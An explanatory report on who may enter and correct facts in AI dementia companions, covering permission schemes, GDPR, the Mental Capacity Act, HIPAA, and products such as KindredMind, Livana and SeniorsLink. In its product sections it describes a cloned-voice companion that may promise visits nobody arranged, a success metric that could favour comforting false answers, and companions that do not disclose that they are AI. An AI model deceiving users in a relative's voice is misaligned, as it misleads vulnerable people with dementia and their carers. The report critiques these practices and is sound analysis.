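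One aide said a family friend had told her that a client had Alzheimer's disease, but the client actually had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The aide gave care based on the wrong diagnosis, and the client reacted badly. She also said that families have a "fixed mindset" about their relative and see nothing wrong with their own instructions, while the care worker may find something different on arrival. An AI companion grounded in the friend's account would have made the same mistake and might have repeated it to every new aide.

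This is an argument for letting aides contribute to the record, but it doesn't show that aides are usually right when they disagree with a family. The families didn't give their side. All 18 aides were Pacific Islanders, and Green and colleagues don't claim that the aides' experiences are typical of the profession.

Care workers were also wary, because they feared that families or agencies would misread what a camera recorded. One designed a button for logging her own activities as supporting evidence. A curated record could also be misread. If Ruth reads "refused her wash" with no explanation, she may blame the aide. A field for the reason would let the aide add that Edith had slept badly and washed after lunch instead.

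*Caring over computing* (Arets, Perugia and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 15 Dutch professionals in residential dementia care, who described learning what residents needed by watching them over time. One resident had become furious because staff kept inviting him to play games, which he didn't like at all. If the first person to notice had recorded this, he could have been spared the later invitations. A relative who thought of him as sociable might never have written that entry.

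The Dutch participants were less sure what to record. When two residents became intimate, one nurse wondered whether to report it and what to write. Staff may need to discuss such a matter with a doctor or psychologist, but that doesn't mean a companion should be able to mention it, or that the resident's children should be able to read about it in a family portal. Deciding who can read an entry therefore needs as much thought as deciding who can change it.

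*MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (Rahman, Nasri and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice companion whose user decides which relatives may view or edit the stored memories, and can withdraw that permission at any time. Twenty older adults tried it in 90-minute sessions. Most valued being able to change what it stored and decide who could see it, and one said she trusted it "significantly more" because she could delete things. A few wanted to keep some of what it stored from their families, including one woman who said, "There are parts of my life that my daughters aren't aware of."

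The participants were not recruited for having dementia, and some of the memories they managed belonged to Alex Mitchell, a fictional user with a year of invented history. Managing Alex's memories in one session is easier than managing one's own record for years while losing the ability to manage it. Rahman and colleagues also leave open whose version to keep when relatives remember an event differently.

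MeBo labels each fact as something the user said or something the software inferred. People with edit access can also correct details, but the paper doesn't describe a label for a relative's contribution. Without one, Mark's entry of "Leeds" could be mistaken for Edith's own memory.

Older users aren't the only people frustrated by AI memories that nobody can edit. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that users of general chatbots complained that the chatbots' memories were inaccurate and wanted to edit them directly.

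### Four ways to share out permission

No study has compared permission schemes for a companion's record in use, so the comparison here rests on the errors each scheme could prevent.

| Scheme | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One family administrator | Siblings overwriting each other | Nobody checks the administrator, and corrections stop if she is ill |
| Roles by type of entry | A son changing a dose, or a nurse rewriting a childhood story | Someone must keep the roles up to date, and the person who notices a mistake may not be allowed to fix it |
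| Two-person approval | One person's slip or self-serving entry | Corrections wait, and the second person may approve without looking |
| The user's proposals held for review | Accidental changes by the user, and the loss of what only she knows | Someone has to read the proposals and answer them |

Having a single administrator is the simplest arrangement for a family to understand. If Ruth has the job, everyone knows who should correct E2. But she also controls the entries about her own visits and her brother's, and care staff who notice a change have to reach her before the record can be updated.

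Assigning editing rights by type of entry matches who knows what fairly well. Nurses would edit care-plan entries, staff and family would edit routines, and relatives would edit the life story. But job titles are an imperfect guide. In Green and colleagues' workshops, nursing assistants described passing observations to nurses, who made the clinical decisions, but an aide working alone in a client's home may have nobody to tell. An aide who can't edit the allergy list still needs a quick way to report that it looks wrong.

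Requiring a second person to approve corrections can make the record less accurate, because it delays good corrections. Suppose caregivers make 100 corrections to routine entries, five of them wrong, and the second person catches three of the five. If those three would otherwise have stayed in the record until a review two months later, approval prevents about 180 days of wrong entries. But if approval takes two days, the companion uses old information for a total of 190 days while the 95 good corrections wait. With these invented figures, approval causes slightly more days of wrong information than it prevents.

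The result changes if the companion stops naming a visiting day while a correction awaits approval, and it also depends on the type of entry. Wrongly deleting an allergy could kill the person with dementia, while leaving a false allergy in the record for another two days does little harm unless she urgently needs that drug. Two-person approval therefore makes most sense for a few changes, such as removing an allergy, recording a death or giving a new person access.

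Holding the user's proposed changes for review fills the gap that AI-Care leaves. When Edith says Bradford, the software would send Mark a proposal to change E5, and he would have to accept it, reject it with a reason, or keep both versions. This fails if nobody reads the proposals, so unanswered ones should eventually go to someone else.

A care home could reasonably combine these schemes. Roles would determine who can write most entries, dangerous changes would need a second approver, and anyone, including Edith, could propose a change. A family of two at home would probably find this far too elaborate, and might do better with one administrator and a log that the other can read.

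### Accuracy and correction under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the United Kingdom's version of it cover most organisations that hold personal information. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what the data are for.

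The purpose matters for E2 because "Ruth visits on Tuesdays" is inaccurate if the companion uses it to answer a question about this week. "Ruth visited on Tuesdays until March" is accurate and can stay.

The duty falls on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. This could be the care home, the companion's maker, or both. Article 2 exempts a list that Ruth keeps purely for family use from the regulation, but the exemption doesn't cover a software supplier's own processing.

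Under Article 16, Edith can have inaccurate data about herself corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding her own statement. This right belongs to her rather than to the entry's author, so a care home can't refuse merely because E5 came from Mark. Ruth also has a right over E2, because that entry is about her too. Article 12 normally gives the controller a month to respond.

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact". If Edith nursed only in Bradford, the entry "Edith nursed in Leeds" is inaccurate, but "Mark believes that she nursed in Leeds" may be accurate. Recording who supplied a fact therefore makes the entry easier to defend and to check.

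Article 18 lets Edith require the controller to restrict its use of a disputed fact while checking it. The controller may keep the data but, with a few exceptions, may not use them. For E5, the companion would stop mentioning Leeds. The same request about E4 would be awkward because the record of a penicillin allergy should not be out of use for a month, so a nurse should settle it the same day. After a correction, Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This should help get the second copy in the care-home office corrected.

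These rights help only if somebody uses them, and Edith may not know what the record contains. The GDPR has no special procedure for adults who can't make such a request themselves. National law determines who can act for them.

### Who can decide for Edith in England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has capacity. Someone lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Under section 3, a person who can retain the information only briefly may still have capacity. Edith may have had capacity when she told the companion in the morning not to share her stories with Mark, even if she has forgotten by teatime.

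A diagnosis of dementia therefore isn't enough to give a relative control of the whole record. Edith may be able to decide who reads her life story but unable to weigh the risks of removing an allergy from her record. Medda and Gong make the same point about their own design, where the software checks that the right permission exists but doesn't assess capacity.

Being next of kin gives Ruth no legal power to decide for her mother, even if she is also the first emergency contact and wrote most of the record. If Edith lacks capacity for a decision, section 4 requires whoever makes it to act in her best interests and, where practicable and appropriate, to consult the people who care for her or take an interest in her welfare. Those people would normally include Ruth and might include Mark, but being consulted would not give either of them the final say.

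Ruth could gain legal authority through a lasting power of attorney, a document in which Edith appoints someone to decide for her. Edith must have capacity when she makes it, and it takes effect only after registration with the Office of the Public Guardian. One type covers health and welfare, and another covers property and financial affairs. A welfare attorney can act only when Edith lacks capacity for the decision, or when the attorney reasonably believes she does. If Edith has not made a lasting power of attorney and no longer can, the Court of Protection can decide for her or appoint a deputy to do so.

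Software that gives every attorney full control from the first day would therefore go too far. The software needs to record which type of power each attorney holds and which decisions it covers. If Edith appointed Ruth and Mark to act jointly, the law in effect requires two-person approval. If she appointed them jointly and severally, either can act alone.

Not every correction requires this. Section 5 protects people who carry out acts of care for someone they reasonably believe lacks capacity, if they act in that person's best interests. That probably covers a care assistant who changes lunch from 12:00 to 12:30, but it would be a poor basis for removing Mark's access to the record because he and Ruth have fallen out.

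### The United States

The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives patients the right to ask for amendments to their health records. It applies to health insurers, organisations that process health claims data, and care providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. It also applies to companies that handle patient information for them.

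Someone with legal authority to make health-care decisions for an adult counts as that adult's personal representative and can ask for an amendment on their behalf. State law determines who has that authority. Many states give it to close relatives in a set order when a patient lacks capacity and has appointed nobody, so a daughter in the United States may have powers that Ruth lacks in England. A provider may refuse to treat someone as a representative if it reasonably believes that the person has abused or neglected the patient, or could endanger the patient, and judges that recognising the person would not be in the patient's interest.

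The provider has 60 days to act on a request and can extend this once by 30 days. It may refuse if the record is already accurate and complete, or if someone else created the information and is still available. A nursing home could therefore refuse to amend E5 because it came from Mark, a ground that the GDPR doesn't offer. Edith could then file a statement of disagreement, which the home would have to link to the disputed entry. Keeping both versions in the companion would be similar, though the companion would also have to mention the disagreement when she asks.

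HIPAA generally doesn't cover a companion that Ruth buys from a shop. If she enters her mother Edith's allergies herself, and the maker isn't working for a provider or insurer, Edith has no HIPAA right to correct them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about privacy, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires some makers of health apps to report breaches, but neither gives Edith a general right to correct an entry. Some state laws go further, such as California's, which lets residents ask larger businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. The same allergy entry may therefore have different legal protection in a nursing home's system than in a companion bought from a shop.

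### Asking again as capacity changes

Edith can make many of these decisions early, while she still finds them easy. She can say whether she wants a curated record, who may write in it, and what her children should never read. Separate answers are more useful than one signed consent to everything, because she may be happy for Ruth to enter visiting days but not to read what Edith says about her marriage.

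Her early answers aren't final. Where an organisation relies on consent, Article 7 of the GDPR lets her withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. That would rule out a consent form she can sign on the companion's screen but cancel only by post. A care home may have another legal basis for keeping its care records, so E4 might stay in the nurse's files even after she withdraws consent to the companion.

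Caregivers should therefore ask her again when they review the record or add a new kind of information to it. They can ask at her best time of day, one question at a time, with the entry in front of her. The decision is still hers if she can understand the question for long enough to weigh it and reply, even if she doesn't remember last year's answer.

If she can't decide for herself, whoever has authority decides in her best interests. The Mental Capacity Act requires them to consider her past and present wishes, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. Such a statement isn't binding here, because the Act makes advance decisions binding only when they refuse medical treatment. Her present behaviour counts too. If she agreed to the companion two years ago but now turns its face to the wall every morning, her earlier agreement is weak evidence that she still wants it.

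The software could treat Edith's requests differently depending on what they would do. If she says she doesn't want Mark reading her stories, it could suspend his access at once and ask someone to talk to her about it, since a week without the stories will do him little harm. If she says a friendly new acquaintance should be able to edit her record, a person should check first.

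## Products on sale and what their makers report

Families who buy a companion get its maker's rules about entries and corrections. KindredMind, a Canadian service, is for people with dementia who ring the same relative many times a day. When the caregiver can't pick up, software answers in a clone of the caregiver's voice, built from recordings. KindredMind (2026) announced in May that the service was available worldwide, from 129 US dollars a month. The software draws on a knowledge base to which the caregiver can add routines, family history, recurring fears and comforting words.

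Kirstin Thomas founded the company with her husband after her mother developed dementia. In *The Calls You Can't Answer* (2026), a podcast interview from UsAgainstAlzheimer's, she said that the caregiver answers questions aloud for about eight minutes, and the software uses the answers to copy the caregiver's voice and start the knowledge base. Thomas said that the facts stay at surface level, with no surnames and no medical or financial details. Edith's penicillin allergy would not be included. But the service can also call the user to remind her to take her medication, and the time of that call will be wrong if the prescription changes.

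After the setup, caregivers can add facts in a dashboard whenever they like, "or not at all". Thomas gave the example that Caden, one of the children her mother asks about, is camping with his girlfriend. That will be false within a week or two, so she will need to remove it, but she didn't mention any end date or reminder to review it.

In *The Two Places I Couldn't Be*, Thomas describes the first day the service worked. Her mother asked whether she was coming on Sunday, and the software said yes in Thomas's voice. Thomas visits almost every day, so this was probably true. She doesn't say whether the knowledge base contained a Sunday visit or the model just gave the comforting answer. She learned of the promise from the summary the service produces after each call, so she could keep it. A caregiver who skipped the tenth summary of the morning might not know the software had made a promise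 in her voice.

### What "resolve" might mean

KindredMind claims to resolve about 90% of dementia-related calls without the caregiver stepping in. Its release doesn't define "resolve" or give the method, number of calls or number of families behind the figure. In its listing on G2, a software marketplace, the company also claims to resolve the anxiety behind the calls, which is a much bigger claim than ending a call without the caregiver.

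Thomas's essay shows how much the definition matters. On that first day her mother rang ten times before lunch, and KindredMind answered every call.

| Possible meaning of "resolved" | Calls resolved that morning |
|---|---|
| The software handled the call without Thomas | Apparently 10 of 10 |
| Her mother didn't ring again before lunch | 1 of 10 |
| Everything her mother heard was true | Unknown |

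One morning is too little evidence to judge by, and the calls may have been about different things. In the UsAgainstAlzheimer's interview, Thomas said that calls become less frequent when a familiar voice answers, but she gave no counts. The company itself says that the person can't remember the last call, so the fear returns within minutes. If so, a call can end warmly without making the next one less likely.

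A false answer could also count as a success. If Edith rings to ask whether Ruth is coming, "Yes, Mum, see you later" would probably end the call sooner than "I'm not sure, I'll have to check", so the wrong answer would score better than the honest one on a measure based on how calls end. To interpret the 90%, a family would need to know how often people rang back within the hour and how often the voice told them something untrue.

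The release cites a 2024 randomised trial in the *International Journal of Neuroscience*, which KindredMind says found that adding a familiar voice to standard dementia care reduced agitation, anxiety and caregiver burden. The trial is evidence for simulated presence therapy, in which people hear a relative's voice while the relative is away, but the company doesn't present it as a trial of its own product. The podcast's host called KindredMind the first tool to offer the therapy through a voice that responds, rather than a fixed recording. If she is right, the trial must have used something else, presumably recordings. This matters for accuracy because a relative chooses every word of a recording, whereas KindredMind's software can say things about Sunday that Thomas never said.

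KindredMind also says its calls follow the Alzheimer Society of Canada's guidance, though according to the release, no organisation mentioned in it has endorsed the product. None of Thomas's accounts describes a study of KindredMind itself.

### Livana and SeniorsLink

Livana, a French phone companion, also copies relatives' voices. A care home in south-west France has been trying it for several weeks, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *أصوات مألوفة وحيوانات أليفة... الذكاء الاصطناعي في خدمة مرضى ألزهايمر* reports that seven of the 29 residents with Alzheimer's disease are testing it. La Gaceta's *La IA y los robots, dos aliados* describes a call in which an 83-year-old woman takes the phone from a care assistant and hears a copy of her grandson Bastien's voice. She proudly tells it that she has paid her taxes, something she repeats all day, and after about ten minutes she gets tired and hangs up.

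Livana's founder, Nicolas Raulin, says that the family and the home's psychologist configure the companion beforehand, and that the family supplies happy moments from the resident's life. Elodie Jammes, a psychologist at the home, says in ETV Bharat's *French Care Facilities Tests New Technologies To Support Alzheimer's Patients* (2026) that staff collected the biographical details with the families' consent and cooperation.

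Happy memories rarely go out of date, and a psychologist who knows the resident may notice one that seems unlikely. But such memories don't help the software answer the questions people ask a grandson. If the woman asked when Bastien was next visiting, it would have to change the subject, reply that it had no information, or invent a date. Infobae's *Francia prueba robots e IA para acompañar a personas con alzhéimer* (2026) adds that the trial doesn't yet allow any conclusion about Livana's effect.

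SeniorsLink is a tablet app with a companion that talks about the user's photographs, music and family. According to the company's policy, *Privacy* (2026), several relatives can contribute to the user's record if the family turns on cloud storage. For each conversation, the software sends the user's preferred name, life story, family relationships, photo captions, song titles and calendar events to a language model from Anthropic.

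Families can also list subjects that the companion shouldn't mention. Ruth might include her father's funeral. The policy doesn't mention this list among the items sent to Anthropic. The software may check for those subjects another way, or the policy may have left the list out. If the model doesn't receive the list, avoiding the funeral would depend on a filter recognising every way of referring to it, such as "the day we said goodbye to Alan".

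The company's policy is not to put an "expiry on memories". Most families would welcome this promise not to delete their photographs, but it also means that an entry about Ruth's visits will stay until somebody removes it. The policy doesn't mention review dates.

SeniorsLink stores a one-sentence summary of each conversation, a note of the user's mood and any sign of distress, but no full transcripts. Leaving out transcripts protects the user's privacy but makes mistakes harder to trace. If the summary was "Edith enjoyed talking about her nursing days", Mark would never learn that she had said Bradford and the companion had said Leeds. KindredMind lets the caregiver read what her mother said, which gives her more to check but reduces her mother's privacy.

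SeniorsLink lets the account holder download all the data in one file. Ruth and Mark could go through it together every few months, although they might find the computer format hard to read.

The table compares the three products using KindredMind's release and Thomas's interview, news reports on Livana, and SeniorsLink's privacy policy. "Not stated" means only that these sources don't give the answer, which may appear in the company's terms or help pages.

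| | KindredMind | Livana | SeniorsLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enters facts? | The caregiver | The family and the home's psychologist | One or more relatives |
| Who can change them? | The caregiver, in a dashboard | Not stated | Relatives can contribute, but the policy doesn't say who may edit whose entries |
| Do entries carry dates? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though calendar events presumably do |
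| Can the user see or dispute them? | Not stated | Not stated | A general right to see and correct data, by e-mail |
| What happens in a record conflict? | The voice doesn't correct the user | Not stated | Not stated |

Only KindredMind has an answer to the last question. Leaving aside the ethics of never correcting a false belief, the rule keeps the software from telling Edith that she nursed in Leeds, but it doesn't get E5 corrected. Thomas describes no feature that compares the user's words with the knowledge base, so Ruth would have to spot "Bradford" in a call summary herself. The service sends the caregiver an immediate alert only when it detects certain words, such as "fallen", "hit" or "fire", or others that the family has added, so "Nobody has visited me" wouldn't trigger one.

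The e-mail contact in SeniorsLink's policy would be little use to Edith if she couldn't write an e-mail. The company promises a reply within 30 days, which is reasonable for a legal request but slow for correcting the day of a visit.

### Companions that ask the user

Some products get most of their facts from the user. *How an AI tool is capturing seniors' memories* (Felts, 2026) describes Lisova, an American app. A caregiver sets it up by adding photographs and inviting relatives. The companion then starts conversations at set times and writes the user's biography from what the user says. Its founder, David Hensley, says the app has collected more than 100 stories from his mother, who has Alzheimer's disease.

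Hensley got the idea when he asked an AI program to talk with his mother about how she met his father. They talked for 45 minutes, and she told it things he had never heard. Some caregivers in Falzarano and colleagues' trial had the same experience. Hensley can't easily check these memories, because his father, the other person who was there, died in 2024. A family might treasure the story even if some details are wrong, but a companion that used it as a fact would need a record that it came from her alone.

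inTouch, which telephones older people, works in a similar way. Speech Technology's *inTouch Launches AI Conversational Companion* reports that it builds up its knowledge from a library of more than 1,400 questions about family, life history and experiences. Wispy is a different sort of product. Elton (2026), in *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia*, watched it guide a woman through making tea by way of smart glasses that recognise objects. For that task, it mostly needs to know what is in the kitchen, not what is in her life story.

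Amical, a company in Québec, makes a telephone with no screen or buttons that connects the user to an AI companion when she picks up the handset. According to Dementia Researcher's *Free AI Companion Phones for UK Dementia Research* (2026), more than 80 care facilities in Québec use it. Amical says in a trade-show listing that the companion can be personalised for each user and that staff have a portal for managing phones and scheduling calls. It doesn't explain in the listing who supplies the personal facts or how anyone corrects them.

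The company is lending phones to British research teams for free and does not restrict what they publish. It says the field needs more research and cites a review that found only nine studies of language-model companions with older adults, half of them with 12 participants or fewer. Three studies of the Amical phone are under way in Canada.

Researchers who borrowed the phones could count the companion's false statements about residents' lives. The conversation data that Amical offers would not be enough, because the company first removes identifying details, and only someone who knows who the resident is can check a statement like "Your daughter comes on Tuesday". The researchers would need either consent to keep the names, or a relative or nurse who could check the conversations at the home.

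### A mistake in a relative's voice

Voice cloning is spreading among these products. Campaign Asia's *AI answers family calls for dementia patients in South Korea* reports that an app called A.I.ways Call also mimics family members and has raised safety concerns. SeniorsLink, by contrast, stopped cloning the voices of living relatives in 2026, for reasons its policy doesn't give. Relatives can now record messages themselves.

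A mistake may be harder to detect when it comes in a relative's voice. The trial that KindredMind cites does not show this, because it measured agitation, anxiety and burden, not whether people noticed errors.

If a smart speaker tells Edith "Ruth comes on Tuesdays", she hears a report about her daughter and might think the machine is wrong. But if she hears "I'll see you on Tuesday, Mum" in Ruth's voice, she hears a promise from Ruth herself, and she has no better source to check it against because Ruth is the one who decides when to visit.

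Edith's usual way of checking, ringing Ruth, might fail too. GPTZone's *KindredMind* (2026) tells families to save the service's number in the user's phone under the caregiver's normal name, though this is a software directory listing and so weaker evidence than the company's own documents. If Edith rang Ruth, she could reach the same software, which would consult the same outdated entry and give the same answer.

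The mistake could then spread to the people around her. Suppose Edith tells a nurse that Ruth has just rung and is coming on Tuesday. The nurse has no reason to doubt it and may write it in the care notes with Ruth as the source. The year-old E2 would then seem to have been newly confirmed by Ruth, the most reliable source, although she has said nothing.

GPTZone also lists a family plan in which up to four caregivers each have a cloned voice but share one knowledge base. If Ruth and Mark both used it, Edith could hear the same wrong day from both clones and reasonably think that two people agreed. A clone can also speak languages the caregiver doesn't, so a daughter who knows no Portuguese might be unable to tell what her clone had said in it.

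On the other hand, a user who hears a relative's cloned voice can compare what it says with what they know about that relative. Edith might not expect a smart speaker to know that Ruth has a new job, but she would find it odd if Ruth didn't. Thomas says that people with dementia pick up on the feeling in a caregiver's voice over the phone. Some users might therefore notice sooner with a clone that something is wrong, even if they can't say what. Researchers could study this without misleading anyone with dementia by asking healthy older volunteers to listen for planted mistakes in a relative's cloned voice and in a stranger's.

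Thomas doesn't tell her mother that the voice is AI. She argues that her mother couldn't understand or remember the explanation, and that what matters is that her mother feels calm. An opinion piece, Research Money's *The friend she needs to call*, argues instead for being honest that the device is not a person. Disclosure matters for accuracy as well as ethics, because a user who believes she is talking to her daughter won't know there is a record to dispute. KindredMind also offers an assistant that doesn't use the caregiver's voice, which Thomas thinks could suit people with mild cognitive impairment. It can tell the caller that her daughter is in a meeting and will ring back in an hour.

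Thomas advises families to use the 14-day free trial to ring the line themselves, pretend to be their relative and ask awkward questions. They could ask about a cancelled visit, a relative who has died and a holiday that isn't in the knowledge base. But the person who makes the call shouldn't be the one who wrote the entries. If Mark asked where Edith had nursed, the voice might answer "Leeds", and he would think it had passed.
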